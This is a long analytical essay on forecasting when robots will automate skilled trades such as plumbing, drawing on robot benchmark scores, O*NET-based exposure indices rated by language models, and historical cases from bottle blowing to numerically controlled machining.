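| Part of the task | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the pipe | Every language model in the humanoid test walked to its goal each time | Reaching into a dark cupboard around bottles and a waste pipe |
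| Shut off the water to the house | None | Finding the main valve, and checking that it has really closed |
| Unscrew the hose and the old valve | 92% for unscrewing a light bulb | Corrosion, and holding the pipe still while turning the valve |
| Start and tighten the new valve | 36% for screwing in a bulb, 89.6% for precise insertion | A seal that must hold pressure, and a thread that the robot can ruin |
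| Reconnect the hose | GPT-6.2 Astra's knots and T-shirts in Ember-0 | Bending a stiff hose into place behind other pipes |
| Turn the water on and check for leaks | None | Noticing a slow leak, and shutting the water off in time |

None of these scores comes from work on pressurized pipes, parts that have corroded in place, or repairs inspected a month later. The scores also do not measure the decision to stop when an old valve will not turn and more force might break the pipe inside the wall. That decision requires much of the embodied judgment in the task, and getting it wrong can lead to the most expensive mistake.

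With the water off, most of the task allows retries. A robot can take a crossed thread apart and start again, at worst with another valve. The exceptions are probably freeing the old valve and leaving the house with the water on. A forecaster should give evidence about these two steps more weight than an average over all the steps, but the table has almost no such evidence. Nobody has shown that robots fail at these steps either, so a missing score should widen the range of forecast dates rather than count as zero.

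### How quickly a low score can rise

Low scores on existing benchmarks are also poor evidence that a trade will take long to automate. Benjie Holson had pointed out how little force and finger control robots' training recordings contained, and he designed household challenges to push robots past those limits. Robots completed many of the challenges within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers could do by vision alone. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but after enough demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots did both without it.

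This weakens the case that automating the trades must wait for better touch sensors. Loosening the seized fitting may still require them, because a camera that can show whether a key is in a lock may not be able to show a pipe beginning to twist inside a wall.

Other scores have also jumped. In 143 valid attempts at Ember-0, no model before GPT-6.2 Astra had unfolded a T-shirt. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, while Google DeepMind's earlier model scored zero on both tasks, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). But a zero can partly reflect the particular test. Gemini Robotics 2 had already scored 32 percent on a dustpan task in results listed on Humanoid.guide.

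Some of these jumps arise because small improvements in each step compound over a long job. Suppose for simplicity that every BEHAVIOR task has 20 independent steps. The 2025 winner's score of 12.4 percent then implies a success rate of about 90 percent per step, and the 2026 score of 41.2 percent implies nearly 96 percent, about the same as the Mercedes-Benz figure if that was for single brackets. The failure rate per step fell by a little more than half, while the share of finished tasks more than tripled. A robot can therefore score low on whole jobs even if it already does most of the steps well.

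Under the same model, if the failure rate per step kept falling at that pace, robots would finish 95 percent of BEHAVIOR tasks in three to four years, around 2030. It could well happen sooner. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress from August 2025 to August 2026, then improved sharply.

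Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasted another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent jump came from two language models whose scores arrived within eight days of each other, so the faster trend rests on little data. But because the two projections differ so much only a year ahead, a current score of one in ten is weak evidence of what robots will be able to do by then.

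## Comparing trades with exposure indices

Benchmarks cover a few dozen tasks, hardly any of them from the trades. To compare plumbers with welders or masons, a forecaster can instead use an exposure index, which scores how closely an occupation's tasks or abilities match what a technology can do or may come to do. An index puts hundreds of occupations on one scale, but recent indices disagree sharply about the trades. In October 2026, one index ranked construction as the most exposed of 22 occupational groups. Another had placed construction among the least exposed a year earlier, although both used the O*NET database.

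O*NET lists about 19,000 tasks for some 900 occupations. It also rates how much each occupation needs each of 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity or oral expression. To build an exposure index, researchers rate either the tasks or the abilities for exposure to a technology, then average the ratings within each occupation. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates are an early example. Language models do most of the rating in the newer indices.

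The most important choice is which question the rater answers, because "Could a robot do this today?" and "Is this the sort of thing robots are for?" can get opposite answers for the same task.

### How dexterity raises a score

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built their index from abilities, starting with a list of what robots do. They used a language model to extract categories from 78 articles, reports and standards and merge them into 16 capabilities, including grasping, tool use, moving over ground, and sensing touch and force.

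A second language model rated how closely each capability is related to each of the 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each pair five times in each of four roles, such as a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. Sartor and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings for each pair and divided by four to get a number between 0 and 1. An ability's relatedness, *R*, is the sum of its numbers for the 16 capabilities.

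Manual dexterity has a relatedness of 7.00, of which 4.00 comes from the four capabilities that involve handling objects. Spatial orientation, which is knowing where one is in relation to other things, has the highest relatedness at 11.75, and writing has the lowest at 0.31. The average over all 52 abilities is about 4.2.

An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of these figures:

*exposure = sum of (w × R) ÷ sum of w*

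The weight *w* is (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7). Importance is O*NET's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much the ability matters in the job. Level is its rating, from 0 to 7, of how much of the ability the job requires. For example, an importance of 4 and a level of 4.4 give a weight of about 0.5. Sartor and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

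Suppose a job needs only manual dexterity and originality, the ability to come up with unusual ideas, which has a relatedness of 2.17. If dexterity has a weight of 0.5 and originality 0.1, exposure before rescaling is:

*(0.5 × 7.00 + 0.1 × 2.17) ÷ 0.6 = 6.2*

If the weights are reversed, exposure is 3.0. The job that relies on manual skill is twice as exposed as the one that relies on ideas.

This reverses the usual argument that dexterity protects trade workers from automation. The index doesn't refute that argument, because it doesn't test whether dexterity delays automation. The language model's instructions were to assume that the robot had the capability in question and to ignore whether present-day robots could match people. Plumbers would therefore get the same score however well robot hands worked.

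The same is true of judgment. O*NET's "problem sensitivity" is the ability to tell that something is wrong or about to go wrong. A plumber uses it to notice when a pipe begins to twist. Its relatedness is 7.80, so a job that needs more of it gets a higher exposure score. Hearing sensitivity has a relatedness of only 1.55, so a mechanic who finds faults by listening gets a lower score for that ability. Neither figure depends on whether a robot would notice a fault.

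Touch is almost missing from the calculation. O*NET's twelve sensory abilities cover sight, hearing and speech, and none of its other 40 abilities is a sense of touch. This is probably one reason the ranking hardly changed when Sartor and colleagues removed touch and force sensing from the list of capabilities. The average occupation moved by 0.4 percentile points, the smallest effect of any capability. This result doesn't show that touch matters little in skilled work, because the data barely measure it.

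### A measure of physical work

Construction and extraction was the most exposed group, at 1.12 standard deviations above the average occupation. Farming followed at 1.07, transportation at 1.01, production at 0.98, and installation and repair at 0.92. Of the 774 occupations, pile-driver operators were the most exposed and university language teachers the least.

A group's average can hide large differences between occupations. Many of the top twenty occupations consist of driving or operating heavy machinery, such as pavers, excavators and logging equipment, and the construction group combines some of these operators with plumbers and masons. Operating an excavator is quite different from plumbing, and the group's score of 1.12 is not specific to either occupation.

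Sartor and colleagues also ran a check that suggests the index mostly measures how physical a job is. They discarded the relatedness figures, scored each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities as one, and scored the other abilities as zero. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. The detailed list of robot capabilities does change the position of some occupations, moving airline pilots up and dancers down, for example.

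The ranking is at least repeatable. When a different language model did all the ratings, the occupation scores correlated at 0.98 with the first set. Seven people rated a sample of 50 pairs and put them in a similar order to the model, but rated 82 percent of them higher than the model did. Sartor and colleagues therefore advise using the index to rank occupations and ignoring the absolute level. They describe the index as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, since it doesn't account for cost, regulation or how well robots perform.

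An average of separate abilities also cannot represent a task that needs several at once. Freeing a seized fitting, for example, takes grip, force and touch together, and a robot that had each ability separately might still fail.

### Which robots exist, and where they work

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff start from what robots can do now. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rate the physical tasks in O*NET. The scale has four levels, which depend on the setting:

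| Level | What robots can do today | Example of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They cannot do the task anywhere | None |
| 1 | They can do it only in a place designed for robots | A factory assembly line |
| 2 | They can do it in a partly ordered workplace | A warehouse |
| 3 | They can do it in an unpredictable place | A public road |

*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working hours. Robots can do 74 percent of that work, or 34 of the 46 percentage points, in at least one of the settings. In unstructured, unpredictable settings, they can do only about one of the 46 points, or about 2 percent of physical work. Both percentages are fair summaries of the same ratings, but they cover different settings.

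The relevant summary depends on the trade. A factory welder works in a place that the employer could redesign for a robot, so level 1 may be enough. A repair plumber needs level 3. Suppose a robot could free a rusted elbow if somebody first clamped the pipe to a workbench under good light. That task would be at level 1 and count towards the 74 percent, even though plumbers usually have to repair pipes where they are installed.

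Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed on this index, while nursing and general repair jobs are not. Anthropic adds that present-day robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled environments. If that is right, irregular surroundings cannot be the only obstacle in repair, and some of the difficulty must lie in the handling, the diagnosis or the judgment. The rating does not show which.

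Sartor and colleagues found that Anthropic's index agrees fairly well with the one built from abilities, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across all 774 occupations. Some occupations still score very differently on the two. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on the ability index and near zero on Anthropic's. Their work demands very precise hands, which raises exposure under the ability index's weighted average, but robots have not been shown to do most of it. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher on Anthropic's index.

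Plumbers may resemble dentists in this respect. Both work in cramped spaces they did not design, often by feel, and a mistake can cause permanent damage.

### Fifty years of jobs that robots can do

Anthropic also compared exposure with changes in wages and employment over the past fifty years, and found that both declined more in the more exposed jobs. This supports the index, since a ranking unrelated to automation would be unlikely to show such a pattern.

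The comparison cannot establish that robots caused the declines. Factory jobs are easy for robots partly because the work is standardised, which also makes it easier to move abroad. Foreign competition could therefore reduce both wages and employment in a job, and the result would still appear to confirm an index of robot exposure. The comparison also cannot show when a trade that robots have hardly entered will be automated, because the past fifty years include no case of robots becoming able to do that kind of work.

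Robots' abilities grew slowly over the period, and each year robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not. They still can't do about 26 percent of physical work in any setting. At that rate, the share would fall to about 21 percent in ten years and halve in about 34 years.

This projection calls for caution because its rate is an average over decades when engineers programmed most robots by hand. Some benchmark scores have recently risen much faster, but researchers chose the benchmark tasks for robots to try, whereas O*NET's tasks come from real jobs. The 2 percent rate is a sensible starting point for work that nobody is trying hard to automate, but it is probably too slow for work that several companies are recording and practising.

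A task also counts toward the rate as soon as robots can do it in any setting, so a trade could move from level 0 to level 1 even if robots could do nothing new in a customer's house.

### The price of a whole job

Anthropic's index is more useful than the others for separating what robots can do from what employers would pay for. Although robots can do 34 percent of all work by hours, they are cost-competitive with people for 0.3 percent of job tasks. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff assume that robot prices keep falling at their past rate, about 3 percent a year, and project that the cost-competitive share of tasks will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. By then a robot would cost about 30 percent of today's price.

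The first price cuts make little difference. A 20 percent fall, which would take about seven years at that rate, raises the cost-competitive share to only 0.8 percent, according to 최.

Packers and welders illustrate why the share is so small. Robots can do 97 percent of a packer's work, so they can compete with packers on cost. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. If wages stayed the same and robot prices fell by 3 percent a year, the costs would be equal after about 53 years.

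That figure applies only if the employer wants to replace the whole job. A shop could buy a robot for the welding and keep a person to move the parts and inspect the joints, much as building firms kept masons beside the bricklaying robot SAM. The robot might then do more than half of the welding long before replacing the welder would be profitable. A forecaster who counts a task as automated once machines do half of it should not use the cost of automating every task in the occupation.

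The forty-year projection also depends on robot prices continuing to fall by about 3 percent a year, as they did in the past. A cheap general-purpose robot could break that trend, especially if the same machine could move the parts, climb the ladder and check the weld. But Anthropic also names customers' preferences, regulation and the limits of robots' abilities as barriers, so a robot that costs less than a worker still might not be used.

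### Scoring tacit knowledge directly

Neither of these indices measures tacit knowledge. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to, using Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox as a guide. Three language models scored O*NET's 19,000 tasks on four features, with 0 for hardest to automate and 2 for easiest:

- Performance variance: how much trained workers differ in speed or quality. Schaal treats small differences as a sign that evolution has already refined the skill, which would make it harder for machines.
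- Tacit knowledge: how much the task depends on experience and judgment that are difficult to put into words.
- Data abundance: how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Algorithmic gap: how much better the human brain is suited to the task than a neural network, for instance because it involves touch or physical manipulation.

A task's score is the unweighted average of its four ratings. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with double weight for those that O*NET lists as core. If the models gave a pipe repair 1 for tacit knowledge and 0 for variance, data and the algorithmic gap, the task would score 0.25 out of a possible 2.

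Schaal grouped the occupations into ten categories. Management, science and other technical work were the most exposed, while maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Riggers, power-line installers and repairers of furnace linings were among the five least exposed occupations. At first sight, this ranking seems to support the idea that tacit knowledge protects trades from automation.

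This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' instructions supplied some of the answers. They included an example for each score. The example of a 0 on the algorithmic gap was repairing plumbing in residential buildings, and the example of a 0 for data was adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound. The instructions warned against relying too heavily on the examples, but they still gave the models the conclusion that plumbing is difficult. Schaal acknowledges a similar risk for software engineering, which also appeared in the examples.

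The definition of tacit knowledge causes a more serious problem. Schaal's instructions base the score on whether entry-level workers usually perform the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. But tacit knowledge is different from seniority. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, but it would probably get a 2, for minimal tacit knowledge, because children can do it. A senior manager's review of a budget might get a 0, even if the manager could explain every step.

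The results fit this suspicion. Schaal found that tasks that looked easy to automate on the other three scores tended to need more tacit knowledge, and that better-paid occupations needed more of it than worse-paid ones. The low exposure of construction and maintenance therefore probably comes from the scores for data, variance and the algorithmic gap, so the index provides hardly any evidence that tacit knowledge protects the trades, even though it includes a score for tacit knowledge.

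The data abundance score probably won't stay valid as AI improves, although Schaal presents the index as a measure of how automatable tasks fundamentally are, which might. If companies such as HUMXN record enough home repairs, a plumbing task's data score could rise from 0 to 2 without any change in the work itself, raising its overall score by half a point.

The index also doesn't distinguish robots from software. It correlates at 0.72 with a well-known index of exposure to language models, and negatively with an older index based on robot patents. In practice, it is closer to a ranking of office work than to a forecast of what robots will be able to do.

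### Asking language models to rate the trades

All three indices rely on language models' judgments, which can vary from model to model. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a test in which three models scored O*NET's tasks for exposure to language models under the same rules. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels. In Schaal's study, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

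Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise, as the near-identical rankings from Sartor and colleagues' two models show, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the models share. Language models are trained on many articles about how safe plumbers are from automation, and they have no experience of doing the work. If their ratings repeat the common opinion, agreement between them is not further evidence for it.

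A forecaster could check this for one trade with little work, because O*NET lists a few dozen tasks or fewer for most occupations. Two people who know the trade could rate each task on Anthropic's four levels without seeing Claude's ratings, then look up the robot demonstrations relevant to any disagreement.

### Indices that leave out physical work

Newspaper rankings of "jobs safe from AI" often use indices of exposure to language models, which exclude physical tasks and so don't measure exposure to robots. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, for example, measure how feasible it is to train a language model on each task in software. They exclude robotics and assign a score of zero to every task that requires substantial physical work, which is 43.9 percent of all tasks. Stonemasons, cement masons and dishwashers all score 0.00 out of 100.

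Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that plumbers rank near the bottom of several exposure indices. Such low scores can still help forecast the automation of quotes, invoices and planning, which Nordqvist expects software to take over long before robots can do the physical work. But a forecaster who used them as evidence that no robot will lay bricks would be treating an assumption as a finding.

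### Five trades on three indices

The ability index and Schaal's index rank construction at opposite ends largely because they score physical work in opposite ways. Sartor and colleagues' formula treats physical work as suited to robots, so it raises exposure, whereas Schaal's treats it as work where the brain has an advantage, so it lowers exposure. Averaging the two would give plumbers a middling score that doesn't measure anything.

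Anthropic's index is the best starting point for estimating capability lag because it is the only one of the three that measures whether robots can do the task. The forecaster should compare the level of each individual task with the setting where the trade works. The ability index is better for estimating which trades would be affected if robots became generally capable. Schaal's four scores are more informative separately than as an average, because a shortage of data may be temporary while a need for physical handling is not.

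When an index reports results by occupational group, the table gives the position of each trade's group. A dash means the headline results do not place the trade. Forecasters can look up electricians and masons in Anthropic's occupation-level data, which covers all 774 occupations in the ability index.

| | Sartor and colleagues | Anthropic | Schaal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | How closely the job's abilities match the kinds of things robots do | Which tasks robots can do today, and in what setting | How far tasks have features that theory links to easy automation |
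| Effect of needing more dexterity | Raises exposure | Lowers exposure if robots have not shown the skill | Usually lowers exposure |
| Repair plumber | Construction: 1st of 22 groups | Probably low, as for general repair | Construction: among the three lowest of ten categories |
| Electrician | Construction: 1st of 22 | – | Construction: among the three lowest; power-line installers are in the bottom five occupations |
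| Mason | Construction: 1st of 22 | – | Construction: among the three lowest |
| Welder | Production: 4th of 22 | Robots can weld, but automating the whole job costs about five times as much as a worker | – |
| General repair worker | Installation and repair: 5th of 22 | Low, even in highly controlled settings | Maintenance: among the three lowest |

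## Testing which features of work have delayed automation

Exposure indices are based on the assumption that features such as dexterity make work easier or harder to automate. This assumption can be checked against history, because machines have already taken over some very skilled manual work but not some work that looks simple. The three features to test are irregular environments, improvisation and embodied judgment. Delays in automation might instead come from limp materials, which change shape when handled, or from errors that are expensive to correct.

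The ideal test would compare two jobs that need the same skill and differ in only one feature, but real pairs are less closely matched. Good yearly figures exist for bottles and for canning tomatoes, but most of the other dates below could be wrong by five years or more.

### Welding and painting in two settings

A spot welder joins two steel sheets by clamping them between electrodes and passing a current through them. A car body needs thousands of these welds. General Motors installed Unimate robot arms to make them at its Lordstown, Ohio, plant around 1970, and by about 1990 robots and other automatic equipment made most of the body welds in large car plants. The robots repeated positions people had taught them, which worked because each body stopped in the same place.

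An American system for welding pipelines by machine also went into use around 1969, even though pipeline crews work outdoors in mud, heat and frost. The crew cut a fresh sloping edge on each pipe end and lined up the ends with a clamp inside the pipe. Small carriages travelled around the joint on a steel band, feeding wire into the weld, while operators watched and made adjustments. The machine got nearly the same joint every time, although the landscape changed from one kilometre to the next.

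Hand welding has lasted longest at tie-ins, where a crew joins two finished sections of pipeline. The crew often cannot move the sections freely or use the inside clamp, so the gap may vary around the pipe, and the welder adjusts by watching the molten metal. Comparing tie-ins with the main line is fairer than comparing pipelines with car plants, because the spot welding in car plants takes little of a pipe welder's skill. The steel, the weather and the cost of a leak are also much the same for tie-ins and main joints, but there are far fewer tie-ins than main joints, which number about 83 per kilometre in a line of 12-metre pipes. A company would therefore have fewer welds over which to recover the cost of a tie-in machine.

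Painting has been automated more in factories than in houses. In the late 1960s Trallfa, a Norwegian maker of wheelbarrows, built a spray-painting robot. A painter led its arm through the job once while a tape recorded the movement, and the robot then repeated it, so nobody had to explain how to turn the wrist at a corner. Trallfa soon sold the robot to other firms. By about 1990 large car makers painted most body exteriors automatically, although they had also changed the process by adopting spinning sprayers that electrically charge the paint so that the metal attracts it.

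The same recording would be useless in a second house, where the windows are in different places. Japanese contractors tried machines for painting the walls of large buildings in the 1980s, some 15 to 20 years after Trallfa's robot, but people still paint nearly all houses. This is partly because a car body reaches the paint booth clean and primed, whereas a house painter may spend more time scraping, filling and covering the carpet than painting. A robot that sprayed as well as any painter would still leave much of that preparation undone.

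### The bottle blowers

If tacit skill protects a craft from automation, it should have protected bottle blowing, because blowers had to judge how glass thickens and flows as it cools. According to the University of Toledo's *Batch, Blow, and Boys*, people still blew nearly all bottles by hand at the end of the nineteenth century, and a main reason was that blowers could control these changes more easily than a machine could.

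*Machinery and Labor*, a 1920s study, describes a team of three skilled men and four boys. A blower gathered a lump of glass on a pipe, rolled it, partly blew it, lowered it into an iron mould and blew until the glass filled the mould. Another man shaped the neck with tools.

Semi-automatic machines that pressed and blew wide-mouthed jars spread from 1898, but a skilled worker still had to gather the right amount of glass. Michael Owens, a bottle blower by trade, eliminated that step with a machine that sucked the required amount straight from the tank. The University of Toledo's *Timeline* dates his first experimental bottles to 1899 and his first fully successful automatic machine to 1902. Factories began using the machine in 1905. Automatic machines made half of American bottles by 1917, an adoption lag of twelve years, and 90 percent by 1924–25.

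Owens's machine took a fixed amount of glass from a hot tank and shaped it in a mould. This required much less of a blower's feel for the glass, which the machine did not have. The trade had made this easier by switching from free blowing to moulds long before anybody automated the blowing.

Twelve years is a long time given how much cheaper the machine was. In 1906 the Owens company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. *Machinery and Labor* gives four causes of delay:

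- The patent owners licensed only a few manufacturers for each kind of bottle.
- Customers who wanted small lots in special shapes stayed with the older methods.
- Manufacturers kept improving the semi-automatic machines.
- The Owens machine did not make light medicine bottles successfully until about 1915.

Only the machine's trouble with light bottles came from the difficulty of the work itself. In 1905 the president of the blowers' union was still convinced that the machine would be limited to heavy bottles.

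### Machining with and without the machinist

A machinist shapes metal on a lathe or milling machine and adjusts the cut by feel, sound and sight. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, recounts how two ways of automating this work competed after the Second World War. General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed one of them, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947, twenty years before Trallfa used the same method. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and the machine could then make identical parts from the tape.

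Numerical control, which MIT engineers demonstrated in 1952, started from the drawing instead. Programmers described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Few of the engineers had machining experience, and they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill without much trouble. They soon found that preparing the instruction tapes was the main obstacle.

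Numerical control prevailed anyway. By 1959 the US military had spent at least $62 million on it, and the Air Force had committed to pay for more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories. Noble attributes the choice partly to the Air Force's need for complex parts cut along four or five axes. Machinists could not do this by hand, so they had no performance to record. But he puts most emphasis on managers, who wanted to set the pace of work. One person who saw record-playback demonstrated asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do".

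In *Forces of Production*, Noble describes a study from 1954 and 1955 that compared MIT's costs for numerical control with estimates from New England machine shops. Most jobs cost more by numerical control, mainly because of programming, but the economists' final report still called the method competitive.

B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, disputed Noble's explanation in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small shops owned most of the numerically controlled machines and bought them because they suited batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. He added that he had never seen a shop switch to them successfully without an experienced machinist in control. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the equipment. Kuttner was probably wrong about who owned the machines, but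 that does not refute his point about batch sizes.

In 1983, perhaps one in twenty American machine tools was numerically controlled, though each could do more work than an ordinary one. Numerically controlled tools probably didn't do half of all machining until the late 1980s or later, at least 30 years after aircraft factories first used them.

The machinist case fits poorly with the idea that tacit knowledge delays automation. Engineers could record a machinist's skill by 1947, before anyone could write a program to replace it. The skill made programs expensive, which probably slowed adoption, but buyers still chose programming over recording, even though recording avoided this problem.

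### Cloth and fruit

Unlike pipeline work, sewing is done indoors at one machine, and the operator may sew the same seam all day. Machines have made the stitches since the mid-nineteenth century, but a person still picks up the pieces of cloth, lines up their edges and guides them under the needle. Cloth stretches, folds and slides, so two pieces cut to the same pattern may not lie the same way.

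Engineers automated narrow tasks such as buttonholes, where a clamp can hold the cloth still. In the 1980s, research programmes in Japan and the United States tried to automate cloth handling for whole garments and built working prototypes, but factories did not adopt them widely. In 2016 an American inventor stiffened cloth with a plastic that washes out in water, which let an ordinary industrial robot handle it like sheet metal and sew a T-shirt. This is good evidence that the cloth's limpness was the obstacle, though it was one demonstration.

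Another pair of cases comes from fruit picking. A machine for harvesting canning tomatoes came into commercial use in California around 1961, and its share of the crop rose from almost none in 1963 to more than half in 1966 and about 95 percent in 1968. The machine cut off the whole plant and shook the fruit loose, while people riding on it sorted the tomatoes. This worked because a plant breeder had spent years developing a tomato that ripened nearly all at once and was firm enough to survive the shaking.

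Strawberries for the fresh market ripen over weeks, grow hidden under leaves and bruise easily. Several companies tested picking robots in the 2010s, but people still pick nearly all of them by hand. Growers cannot simply breed a tougher plant and shake the fruit off, because strawberries sold in shops must be undamaged, unlike canning tomatoes, which can arrive with split skins.

### The codes in one table

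The codes below describe the work as people did or still do it. "Copied" means the machine repeated a worker's movements or positions it had been taught, and "changed" means it used a different process.

| Work | First working machine | Half of the work | Method | Irregular environment | Improvisation | Embodied judgment | Limp material | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot welding, car bodies | 1960s | By about 1990 | Copied | No | No | No | No | No |
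| Pipeline welds, main line | About 1969 | Unclear | Changed | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pipeline welds, tie-ins | Unclear | Not yet | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Painting car bodies | About 1967 | By about 1990 | Copied, then changed | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Painting houses | 1980s | Not yet | Changed | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Blowing bottles | 1902 | 1917 | Changed | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
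| Machining | 1947 | Late 1980s or later | Copied, but changed won | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Guiding cloth | 1980s | Not yet | Changed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picking canning tomatoes | About 1960 | 1966 | Changed | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Picking fresh strawberries | 2010s | Not yet | Copied | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Some of these codes are debatable. A second coder might mark molten glass as limp, since it has no shape of its own either. It gets a "partly" because, unlike cloth, it keeps its shape once it has cooled in the mould.

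Of the features tested, an irregular environment best separates the cases where machines came to do half of the work from those where they did not. Machines have not reached that share in any of the three cases marked "yes" for this feature. They reached it in five of the six other cases with a known outcome, all except cloth.

The need for embodied judgment is a poor predictor of how quickly these jobs were automated. Among the jobs that needed it, machines took 12 years to go from first paid use to doing half of the work in bottle making, about 20 in car painting and 30 or more in machining. Among those that needed little, spot welding also took about 20 years and tomato harvesting about 5. Judgment might therefore slow adoption a little, but replacing one case could reverse the comparison.

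Ten cases can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. In four of the nine with a known outcome, machines failed to reach half of the work. If those four failures had fallen at random, they would have included all three irregular cases one time in 21. That would be suggestive in a random sample, but these cases are well known, and people often tell them because they contrast. Adding a single counterexample makes the pattern much weaker. Tree harvesters were cutting most of the timber in Sweden and Finland by the 1990s, in forests that differ from one slope to the next. If they count as automation, even though a driver controls the arm, the resulting split would arise by chance about one time in eight.

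### Wages, volume and trade unions

Volume is the most troublesome confounder because high-volume work also tends to be regular. A car plant makes the same body thousands of times, which pays for the robots and the fixtures that hold each body in place. House painting has neither the volume nor the regularity. An irregular environment may therefore partly be a proxy for too few repeats to pay for a machine. The pipeline case supports this reading, since machines succeeded outdoors once crews could give them thousands of similar joints. The bottle case does too, since small, special orders stayed with the older methods longest even though they came from the same kind of hot, orderly factory.

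Wages differed as well. Bottle blowers earned about seven dollars a day in 1905, very high pay for a skilled trade. Their employers argued in 1909 that such wages kept experimental machines profitable until inventors had perfected them. The union reluctantly accepted lower piece rates, mostly on bottles that the Owens machine was already making, but *Machinery and Labor* found no appreciable effect on the loss of work. This is unsurprising, because at 1906 costs a 20 percent cut would have lowered the hand labour cost from $1.47 to about $1.18, still nearly twelve times the machine's labour cost, although manufacturers also had to pay for the machine.

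Wages probably mattered more in clothing. Companies could move sewing to countries where workers earned far less, so they had less reason to buy expensive machines that handled cloth badly. The table cannot show how much of the delay in sewing came from limp cloth and how much from cheap labour. The loss of workers also sped up adoption of the tomato harvester, because the programme that had brought Mexican farm workers to California ended in 1964, just before growers bought the machines in large numbers.

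Trade unions delayed automation less than one might expect. In the early 1890s, one glassworkers' union limited output on a new machine so that its jars cost as much in labour as hand-made ones. The machine's owner stopped making jars in his own factory and licensed the machine to non-union firms. The bottle blowers' union later welcomed semi-automatic machines because its members operated them. In machining, if Noble is right, the strength of the workforce made managers keener to automate and influenced which machine they chose.

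### Statistical tests of job features

Regression studies cover far more work than a table of ten cases, but none measures all five features. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* says research that checks automation predictions against data is still "nascent".

The best historical test uses an 1899 US Department of Labor report, for which government agents recorded, step by step, how people made hundreds of products by old hand methods and how the most modern factories made them. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, analysed 4,398 hand operations (such as cutting out the sock linings of a shoe), or small groups of them, that the agents had matched to factory operations. The factories used powered machinery, almost always driven by steam, in 55 percent of the matches.

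Under the hand methods, skilled manual workers accounted for an average of 44.0 percent of the time in operations that factories later mechanised, and 41.9 percent in those that stayed unpowered. If skill had protected work from machines, the share should have been higher in the operations that stayed unpowered.

The type of action was a much better predictor. Without looking at the report, a team member who knew the history of technology sorted the main verbs into actions that a machine somewhere could do by 1900, such as cutting, sewing and smoothing, and other actions, such as overseeing, finishing and marking. Among operations for the same product, those with a verb from the first group were 31.5 percentage points more likely to use power.

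This result is partly circular, because someone who knows the history knows which machines people had invented. The study also counted an operation as mechanised if it used a power source at any point, so sewing counts even though a person still guided the cloth. The skill measure comes from job titles and reflects training as well as tacit knowledge. Every operation in the sample belongs to manufacturing, so the study provides no evidence about repair work or building sites. Within factories, though, it is strong evidence that skilled workers' tasks were no less likely to be mechanised than anyone else's.

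Machines were also only part of the change in those factories. An earlier study using the same report, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), attributed a quarter to a third of the factories' productivity gain to powered machinery. The later study found that mechanisation explained about 16 percent of the shift towards less skilled workers, and that dividing work into narrower jobs explained considerably more.

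*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation explained about 15 percent of the variation. The 25 best predictors among 251 O*NET job features explained about 55 percent, though selecting them this way makes the fit look somewhat better than it would be on new data.

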